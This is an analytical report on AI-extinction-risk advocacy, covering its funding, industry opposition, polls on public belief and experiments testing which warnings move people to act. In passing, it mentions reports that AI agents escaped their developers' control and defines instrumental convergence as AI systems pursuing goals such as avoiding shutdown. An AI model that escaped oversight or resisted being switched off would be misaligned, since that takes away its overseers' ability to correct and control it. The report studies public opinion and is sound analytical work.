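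These ties probably make the movement gentler on AI companies. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares would lose a great deal if governments banned superintelligence, and so has more reason to prefer moderate rules that Anthropic can afford. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risked being too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them badly. Andreessen's argument therefore has some force against modest licensing or testing rules, but not against Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide halt, which would leave no company with frontier AI to sell.

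### Who pays for the warnings

For about a decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Since 2025, some of the money has gone to video creators. In early 2026, the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of what they made in that time concern AI's effects on society. Qualifying topics included extinction but also automation at work, the main subject of Janet Oganah, a fellow with a mostly female audience on TikTok.

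ControlAI, the group that briefs British politicians, also pays for videos. Its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Tarbell fellowship pays reporters to cover AI at outlets such as Bloomberg and the Guardian, partly with Open Philanthropy's money, according to *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account in The Dossier.

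Donors pay to spread extinction warnings, and audiences are entitled to know who those donors are. Concealment would be more serious. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that people from the AI safety world set up Humans First without disclosing their connection to it, and designed it to look like a bipartisan uprising. The AI researcher Andrew Ng also complains that campaigners test messages to find the most alarming ones.

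Disclosed funding does not show that a belief is insincere, let alone false. Donors usually fund people who already agree with them, and Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before anyone paid YouTubers to do so. Payment also does not guarantee agreement. Hank Green, who presented the sponsored SciShow episode, said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

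Some believers have also given up money. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI would kill everyone, reportedly two months before he would have received his shares. His announcement drew more than 170 million views. Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that an organised network helped him stage the resignation, but concedes that his fear "seems heartfelt". Lambert thinks Coxon had no idea how far the story would spread, and that it did so because fear attracts attention and a year of AI news had prepared the public for it. Even if Goertzel is right about the planning, it would not show that Coxon's fear was insincere, because people also plan campaigns for things they believe.

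The Seismic Foundation, which itself campaigns on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk last among their worries about AI, below jobs and relationships. This also counts against Sacks's explanation for public distrust. If donors had manufactured the public's dislike of AI by spreading fear of extinction, extinction should rank higher.

### The industry's own campaign

Sacks has interests of his own. The Revolving Door Project, a group that opposes corporate influence in government, describes him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who steered federal policy to the industry's benefit. He has since started an AI super PAC. Andreessen's firm helped fund another, Leading the Future, which began with more than $100 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin,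 2026). At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's video programme would take more than 80 years to spend that much. But this comparison understates the safety side's spending, because its donors have spent far more on research and institutions, and its super PACs outspent the industry's in the 2026 elections.

Industry advocates of light regulation evidently found it useful to talk about present harms too. In November 2025, Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described advertisements from the non-profit arm of an AI industry super PAC. The advertisements urged lawmakers to protect children, jobs and intellectual property by passing AI standards that would let American companies win.

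After Coxon resigned, the accusation of manufactured alarm spread quickly online. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. Many of the most active accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm, other industry groups or the White House. Around the same time, Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

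Tyler Johnston sympathises with the advocates, though he concedes that they are well funded and deserve scrutiny. He searched for accounts that promoted the accusation, so his figures do not measure how much of the wider criticism came from the industry, and he found some prolific critics with no known ties to it. The resignation also reached so many people that a sudden burst of posts would be expected even without coordination. The industry's money is no better evidence that Sacks is wrong than Moskovitz's money is that Coxon is wrong.

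## Do extinction warnings change what people believe?

David Sacks and the campaigners he attacks both assume that extinction warnings change people's minds. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI might threaten humanity, but a majority already endorsed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in 2023, long before the paid videos and the resignations. The few studies that tested warnings directly suggest that they can shift the views of people who are new to the subject, but there is little sign so far that they shift the views of experts.

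### Agreement with the 2023 statement

In 2023 pollsters showed Americans the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, reports that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two other surveys with the same wording. A YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found 70% agreement in July 2023, while about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024.

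These polls are weak evidence that the statement persuaded anyone, because they measured opinion only after it was published. It was also easy to agree, since a respondent could think extinction very unlikely and still believe AI belongs on a list of global priorities. Pollsters did not ask respondents what they would give up to prevent extinction.

People can also agree with both sides of an argument if a pollster presents each side separately. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans about AI with expert-level or superhuman abilities, majorities accepted its benefits as a good reason to develop it and its risks as a good reason not to.

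### What the 2026 polls asked

The risk of human extinction from AI was back in the news by September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and reports emerged that AI agents had escaped their developers' control. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Two weeks earlier, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome.

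Other polls produced much lower figures. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). But in a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults the previous October, 53% called it likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The table adds two results from an April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities.

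| Date | What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| April 2023 | AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
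| September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | About two-thirds | The Express Tribune |
| September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Much of the variation probably comes from differences between the questions. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance could honestly tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned and tell The Argument that it is unlikely. Whether a question sets a time limit also matters. In the same month that Rethink Priorities got 9% and 22%, a YouGov poll with no time limit found that 44% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to cause extinction.

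People can also agree that AI could threaten human survival without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of a system that nobody controls. When Quinnipiac asked which danger concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so many evidently have both fears.

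Support for a pause depends on the alternatives offered, and some supporters would apparently accept a slowdown instead. In April 2023, 51% of respondents told Rethink Priorities that they would support a pause on some AI research, and 25% were opposed. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate one. But when Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that more people preferred slowing down to stopping.

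Milder propositions get larger majorities. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of adults said "too fast" and only 8% said "too slow". About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down, a condition few voters would probably oppose.

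### Agreement without worry

Rethink Priorities asked American adults how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. In April 2023, 72% said only a little or not at all. By the summer of 2024, that share had fallen to 60%.

Part of the explanation is that "concerned" has several meanings. A respondent may mean that she thinks an event is likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that she feels anxious about it. Someone who feels no anxiety about AI can therefore truthfully say she is very concerned about human extinction. Rethink Priorities also warned that the subject was new to most people, so some of their answers might be "pseudo-opinions" formed on the spot.

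Embarrassment could instead have made people hide a real fear. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of the population they thought expected extinction within ten years, since people may be franker about others than about themselves. The median guess was 13%, close to the 9% who said they expected it themselves.

People are also much readier to call something a danger than to rank it above other dangers. When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, fewer than chose asteroids. YouGov found in March 2026 that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation.

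An issue's salience depends on how voters rank it against other issues. In The Argument's poll, expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter ranked it as a leading political issue. The poll found that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and a quarter of all voters thought so but did not rank AI as an important issue. That leaves about 2 percentage points, so roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely gave AI a high rank, compared with the 6% of all voters who put it among their top two issues. The 7% is very approximate because of rounding.

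Rethink Priorities found something similar for worry. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about AI, and this link was stronger than the link between worry and expecting extinction. Losing a job may be easier to imagine than the end of the species, and a worker can at least think about how to adapt. Answers to the question about overall harm might also have reflected every other fear a person had about AI.

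How distant a risk is from people's own lives probably matters too. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports an October 2025 study in which 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among the study's 16 concerns.

### Why some people disagreed

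In a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities asked people to explain their answer to the extinction statement and sorted the comments of the 31.2% who disagreed. The most common objection, in 36% of those comments, was that other problems mattered more. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Many named climate change. The objection that other problems mattered more was more common among younger people who disagreed (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%).

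Another 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, though some of them expected other serious harm. Some respondents (21.6%) thought AI was not a threat yet. One person doubted the danger because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably transcribe a text message. Smaller groups said that humans would always control AI (8.8%), that it had important benefits (8.8%), or that it lacked the intelligence, feelings or independence to cause harm (5%). Only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

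The most common complaint was about where AI ranked among other risks, and people who make it may still support rules on AI. The sentence invited this complaint by naming pandemics and nuclear war. An advocate who left out the comparison might meet less resistance, but she would lose a quick way to tell listeners that she means everyone's death rather than the loss of some jobs.

The people who answered "not yet" were talking about the AI of 2023, and some would probably answer differently after three years of progress. But they could still apply the same reasoning to more capable AI. Many wanted to leave the issue off the agenda because AI could not yet kill everyone, and they did not consider how long a government might need to prepare.

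### Did concern about losing control halve?

According to a 2026 forum post, the Seismic Foundation found that public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Months before the post, Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, had written that such concern was holding steady at around 60% in various polls. If the post is right, people became much less worried during the same years in which advocates went public.

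Seismic ran its survey only once, in June 2025, so the survey cannot show a fall. The press release for the report, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), does not mention one. It gives 67% as the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. The 36% matches the share of American adults who were concerned that AI would end the human race in a late-2024 YouGov poll of 1,110 people, described by MarketingProfs. These matches may be coincidences, but nothing in Seismic's survey supports the claim, and the most likely explanation is that somebody combined the answers to two different questions.

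In the October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll, 63% of respondents thought AI was likely to escape human control, while 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity. Comparing answers about control in one year with answers about extinction in a later year would therefore show a drop even if nobody had changed their mind.

That 63% is close to Trippenbach and colleagues' figure of around 60%, though the result also depends on the question format. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% were concerned in the summer of 2025. Its respondents could choose from three levels of concern (somewhat, very or extremely concerned) but had only one option for saying they were not concerned.

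YouGov's polling on the end of the human race gives a better trend because YouGov asked nearly the same question each time. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, a drop of about a fifth rather than a half. YouGov then reported a rise between March 2025 and a later poll that year.

General attitudes to AI have become more negative. New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Pew ran the survey in June 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, so the book cannot explain the rise. People could instead have been reacting to what they saw AI doing at work or at their children's school. According to Gallup (2026), the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, after two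 years of gradual improvement.

Two Quinnipiac polls, from March and late September 2026, provide a rough test of how a highly publicised warning affects opinion. Coxon resigned between the two polls, which both asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In the second, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. People may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI's effect on daily life, but the publicity apparently did not turn the public against AI in general.

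There are some signs that the salience of AI is rising. AI ranked low in Seismic's five-country survey in 2025. GZERO Media (2026) described a later survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First, which is unrelated to the American political network of the same name. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration. That share is much higher than the 6% in The Argument's poll, but that poll asked voters to choose only two current issues, so they were less likely to include AI than people listing worries about the future.

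### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections to his case, and then took audience questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and could match both sets of answers for 89 of the about 180 people who attended.

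The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, a shift of only one range. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

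The effect depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the subject. The table excludes one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

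The four groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with better-informed people. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could better appreciate the objections, for example that models trained on human writing may understand human values more easily. This is possible, but only two experts changed their answer.

Average confidence also rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among the newcomers. Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

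The audience was very different from the general public. These people chose to attend a lecture on a book whose title says that everyone will die, and their average estimate was already about 50%. On a similar question in a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an average of 16.2%, though that survey did not ask them to assume that development would go unimpeded. Half the audience is also missing from the results because forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early or lost interest because the talk had not convinced them, the average rise is too high.

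There was no control group either. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if upward moves were as common as they observed than if people were equally likely to move up or down. That makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't show which part of the evening caused the change. An hour spent thinking about AI might have raised some estimates even without Soares. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half of the people who wanted to attend to a different talk and asking both groups the same questions.

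Some people may also have given the answer they thought Soares wanted. The survey was anonymous, which reduces this risk, but they had just heard him argue for an hour and knew which answer he would prefer. People also answered the familiarity question only after the talk. Someone impressed by it might have decided that she had known very little before, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were.

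Soares was therefore the speaker and an author of both the book and the study, and his co-author had moderated the conversation. They acknowledge most of these limitations, but both had reason to hope that the event had worked. They did not contact the audience again, so it is unknown how long the new estimates lasted.

Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, which had a control group, are better evidence that warnings can change beliefs. The Harvard study weakly suggests that the listener's prior knowledge matters, and that a warning may persuade people new to the topic even when they also hear objections to it.

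### Readings for AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether reading about the dangers of AI would change the minds of people who work on it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read a randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again.

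Three of the four passages were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of several new technologies; and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, did not mention extinction and served as the control. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. The experts rated Russell's the most convincing. Some readers objected to forecasts that simply extended a line on a graph.

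Field suggests that the experts' worldviews were resistant to change, but his experiment was too small to establish that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, and an expert may have seen the arguments many times before.

About 63% of the experts in Field's sample had never heard of the technical term "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. It means the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But his sample included safety researchers, who had presumably learned such terms because they were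 already worried.

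## Which messages make people act?

Persuading people that AI is dangerous may not get them to act. An American and a British study compared messages about AI's harms by how well they might get people to act, and extinction came last in both. This is the best evidence coalition builders have for starting with other harms. But the American researchers asked people to choose between messages and did not track what they did afterwards, and the reported British scores do not show how far apart the messages were.

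### The American test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, the campaigners who recommend leading with everyday harms, surveyed 1,063 Americans online. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

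The researchers used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. The method makes people choose between messages, whereas many would have given high marks to everything if asked to rate each one out of ten.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so their wording seems to have mattered least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

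The ranking of themes varied between groups. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to jobs and children, those aged 25 to 34 to inequality, and Trump voters were among the few who liked the messages about weapons. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk ranked lowest "across all demographics", but in the paper's breakdown it ranked second to last in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That exception might matter to a protest group that recruits students.

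One bad message can also lower the average for a whole theme. "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so poorly that the average for mental health rises to about zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the way a message presents it, which may well be true of jobs and children. But they tested only three messages about extinction, and a fourth might have done better.

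### Why some message had to come last

Each person saw 60 messages in total (15 questions with four messages each). Spread over 18 messages, that is about 3.3 appearances per message for each person, or roughly 3,500 in the whole survey. The simplest way to score a message is:

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

The result lies between −1 and +1. Every question produces exactly one "most" and one "least", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores average zero. Unless the scores all tie, some will be negative, even if every message would get people to act.

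Suppose 100 people each compare four messages once. In a separate experiment, researchers show one of the messages to each of four other groups of 100 people, then offer them a petition.

| Message (all counts invented) | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | MaxDiff score | Signatures from 100 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 | 32 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 | 31 |
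| Electricity bills | 15 | 25 | −0.10 | 30 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 | 29 |

Suppose also that 20 out of 100 people sign the petition without reading anything. Then all four messages add signatures, including nine for extinction and 12 for jobs. A campaigner who saw only the MaxDiff scores would think the extinction message had failed badly. The scores could be the same even if none of the messages added any signatures, because a MaxDiff survey has no comparison group that reads nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action". Their test can show that people found other messages more compelling, but not that the extinction messages had no effect.

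The score also hides disagreement. A message that half of people find the most compelling and half find the least compelling scores zero, and so does a message that nobody picks as either. A political party that needs a majority might treat the two alike, but a campaign looking for volunteers should much prefer the first, because it needs a small number of people who care a great deal.

In a footnote to their paper, Trippenbach and colleagues say that they and others in AI safety were all "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They infer that such people are unusual, which is probably right. Their account also means that the people who ran the test had themselves been moved to act by the theme that came last with the American public.

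The researchers also had a stake in the result. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which was telling the press before the test that people cared about AI because of its effects on their children, relationships, jobs and mental health. The poor score for mental health suggests that the researchers did not simply get the answers they wanted. But they wrote both the messages they expected to do well and the ones they expected to do badly, and people can easily write better lines for arguments they believe in.

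### The British trial

Social Change Lab, which studies protest, set out to measure action more directly. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back charitable projects, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who are concerned about AI and the few who take part in campaigns. The lab planned experiments in Britain and the United States with eight groups in each. Participants would read about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance or existential risk. The lab would then record what they said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

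*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology founder new to AI safety, describes the British trial that followed in March 2026. The lab preregistered the trial, which randomised 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act, messages about environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

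These figures need some caution because the post is not always accurate. It is the source of the doubtful claim that public concern about losing control of AI halved in two years. It also misreports one of the three psychological barriers in Trippenbach and colleagues' paper, replacing their point about personal relevance with one about stories needing a hero and a victim. However, *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how*, a page from the AI messaging advice project Safe to Say, gives the same date and sample size for the trial.

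Even if the scores are right, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers acted. The 100 probably marks the harm that did best, with the others scaled to match. Suppose that zero stands for people who read nothing, and that 20% of them sign a petition. The figures in the two right-hand columns below are invented, and each column fits the reported scores.

| Harm | Reported index | Share who sign, large differences (invented) | Share who sign, small differences (invented) |
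|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | 40.0% | 22.0% |
| Jobs | 58 | 31.6% | 21.2% |
| Relationships | 38 | 27.6% | 20.8% |
| Extinction | 14 | 22.8% | 20.3% |

A campaigner who wants signatures should stop leading with extinction if the differences are large, but if they are small, she may as well talk about whichever harm she knows best. Small differences would be hard to tell from chance. If the lab divided its participants equally into eight groups, each had about 430 people. With around a quarter of them signing, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be about six percentage points, three times the whole range in the last column.

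The petition is the most valuable part of the trial because it measured what people did rather than what they predicted they would do. More than a quarter signed, but that figure combines everyone in the study, so it cannot show which harm produced the signatures. It also doesn't show how many people would have signed without reading anything. The post also cites a poll in which 89% of British people wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers. If the participants held similar views, most of those who wanted regulation did not sign the petition even when it was offered to them.

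The lab also looked for what separated people who acted from people who were only concerned. According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act if the harm was already happening and if it affected others, especially those they felt responsible for. These findings fit data centres well, because a resident can be angry with a named company for raising her neighbours' bills this year.

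The link between anger and action may not be causal, though. The lab could randomize what people read but not how angry they were, and someone who already hated technology companies might have been both angrier and quicker to sign. If anger does cause action, extinction warnings may have done badly partly because they tend to describe a future machine that nobody can be angry with yet. A version about executives who knowingly risk other people's lives might do better, and a later trial could compare the two.

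Social Change Lab has a stake in the results. In a June 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence, it regretted the lack of a leading public voice for AI safety and called for people who could explain the threats "in human terms and move us to act". In its Manifund proposal, it promised funders at least three to five areas of concern and message framings that increase people's intention to act, so finding that no message worked would have been awkward. The lab also has ties to climate activism, as the Climate Emergency Fund was one of its recent funders and the lab's founder used to work with Extinction Rebellion. There is no sign that these ties helped environmental harms to come first. Preregistration makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards, but it doesn't show how well each passage was written.

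### Why jobs did better in America

Jobs ranked well above extinction in both studies. It came first in the American study, by Trippenbach and colleagues, but far behind the environment in the British one. This is partly because the American study did not include an environmental message, and jobs might not have come first if it had.

Place and timing could also matter. The American researchers suggest that inflation and rising living costs made people more anxious about work, and that global security concerns probably raised the scores for weapons of mass destruction. In Britain, the lab noticed that anger about child safety rose sharply in people's written answers during the week when the scandal over Grok's fake intimate images peaked. If news can change people's concerns that quickly, a ranking of messages may be out of date within a month.

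A message can be compelling without making people act, which may explain why jobs won when Americans chose the most compelling message but did only moderately well when the British lab measured willingness to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A bookkeeper who fears that AI will replace her may find a message about jobs very persuasive and respond by signing up for a course. Someone who objects to a data centre can't solve the problem on her own except by moving house, so she may go to the council meeting.

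If that is right, a campaign about jobs has to show workers something they can do together, such as bargain through a union or press for a particular law. Otherwise it may attract plenty of attention but few volunteers.

Children coming second in the United States does not necessarily contradict the score of only 38 for harms to relationships in Britain, because these are different subjects. Many people who don't mind an adult having an AI companion would object to a child having one. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* predicts that relationship harms would score much higher if the message were about children. It points out that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion and that many parents are worried. But this is evidence of exposure and concern, and the post warns that concern does not always lead to action.

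### What people say will move them

The American test depends on people knowing which message would get them to act, and a climate campaign offers a reason to doubt that they do. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don’t ask*, report an experiment with Extinction Rebellion's British branch that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. In the week before a local climate talk, each user saw one randomly chosen version of an advertisement for it. Some versions politely invited people to come, while others directly urged them to. The pictures showed protests, climate impacts such as flooding, or a diverse group of people.

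People in earlier focus groups had said they preferred the polite invitations, but on Facebook the urgent versions drew more clicks, especially alongside pictures of climate damage. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) also reports that pictures of diverse groups, which the campaigners had meant to be welcoming, were less effective. Users aged 45 and over were more likely to click. Although the test was large, its results varied across the three British cities, with the messages working best in Birmingham and least well in Cardiff.

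The experiment shows that a campaign that followed its focus groups would have chosen the weaker advertisement. It cannot show that individuals misjudged themselves, because the people in the focus groups were not the people who saw the advertisements. Shreedhar's summary, "Asking nicely backfires", is a little too strong, because the polite advertisements may still have attracted more people than no advertisement would have.

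This result gives AI campaigners less reason to trust rankings based on which messages people say they find compelling, but it does not reverse those rankings. Shreedhar and colleagues compared different ways of promoting the same kind of event. They did not compare climate change with another issue, so their result does not imply that messages about extinction would outperform messages about jobs if researchers counted clicks.

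A reliable difference can also be small. Suppose, with invented figures, that 175,000 people see each of two advertisements, and that 1.0% click on the first and 1.1% on the second. With so many people, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the second advertisement gets only 175 more clicks, and if one in 20 of those extra people attends the talk, the audience grows by about nine.

A large British study of AI messages measured responses further removed from action than those in the Facebook trial. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI* draws on a survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025 and five focus groups. Respondents also rated the persuasiveness of five policy messages, moment by moment, on a scale from 0 to 100. Messages about copyright, investment in infrastructure and safeguards for workers scored between 71 and 76.

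The report concludes that the best messages all named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. The advice is sensible and fits the British finding about anger, since it is easier to be angry with a particular company or minister. But five messages are too few to establish a rule. They differed in subject as well as structure, so a message about copyright might have done well because people like artists. To test the rule, Diffusion would need to remove the named culprit from half the copies of one message and compare the results.

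A more useful result from the study is that messages offering a hopeful vision without naming anyone responsible for delivering it rated well while people were listening, but their ratings fell sharply once people had time to reflect. If ratings can change that much within one survey, they are a poor guide to what someone will do next month. Diffusion ran the study with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, according to Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*. Diffusion promises readers words that work on both Reform and Green voters, so it has an incentive to find that wording matters a lot.

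### From a signature to a movement

Signing a petition or clicking on an advertisement takes a minute or less, but a movement needs people who will give up their evenings for years. The first possible failure listed in the lab's own Manifund proposal is that messages that work in controlled settings might not lead to real-world mobilisation.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that real behaviour already confirms the trial. It compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But marching takes more effort than signing a petition, and the residents had a specific project to oppose and local officials who could reject it. Nobody in London had the power to end the race to superintelligence. The petition may have succeeded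 partly because its goal was achievable, and not only because people cared more about their water and electricity than about extinction.

Researchers could separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the request by giving people the same extinction message with different requests. They might ask one group to join a march and another to email their MP about a bill due for a vote that week. If people in the second group were much more likely to act, campaigners who fear extinction would need to improve their request before changing the subject.

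Averages are also a poor guide to which messages produce lasting activists. Suppose 1,000 people read about jobs, and 300 sign a petition but only three are still campaigning a year later. Another 1,000 read about extinction, and 200 sign but six are still campaigning after a year. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could just as easily favour jobs, but in this example anyone who chose a message by counting signatures would pick the one that produced half as many activists. Extinction warnings do recruit some lasting activists, such as John Sherman, who started campaigning after reading Yudkowsky's TIME article.

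Trippenbach and colleagues accept that some people are much more likely to act than others. They sorted people into 20 groups using answers from the five-country survey of June 2025, and they recommend two groups whose members are interested in AI's effects and regularly take part in politics. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI often and join protests much more than average. They are twice as likely as other people to think AI could soon do almost everything in their jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are somewhat older and wealthier, vote often and sign petitions. They worry more about future generations than about their own jobs, and they see AI's existential risks as adding to the dangers the world already faces.

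The message about jobs that won the American test might appeal to the first group but not interest the second. A warning about the future of humanity, placed alongside war and climate change, might reach some World Guardians even though it came last with the public as a whole. Both groups are easier to mobilise partly because the researchers picked them for their record of civic action. They might turn out for many other causes too, so AI campaigners would have to compete for their time.

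Sherman wants to lead people from everyday worries to superintelligence, but message tests usually cover one subject at a time. Tests that present each harm separately cannot show whether people will follow him that far, although Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports good reactions to a script that moves from current problems to future ones. Besides a good script, a movement needs other things, including leaders, money, networks and media attention, according to Social Change Lab's article in Waging Nonviolence.

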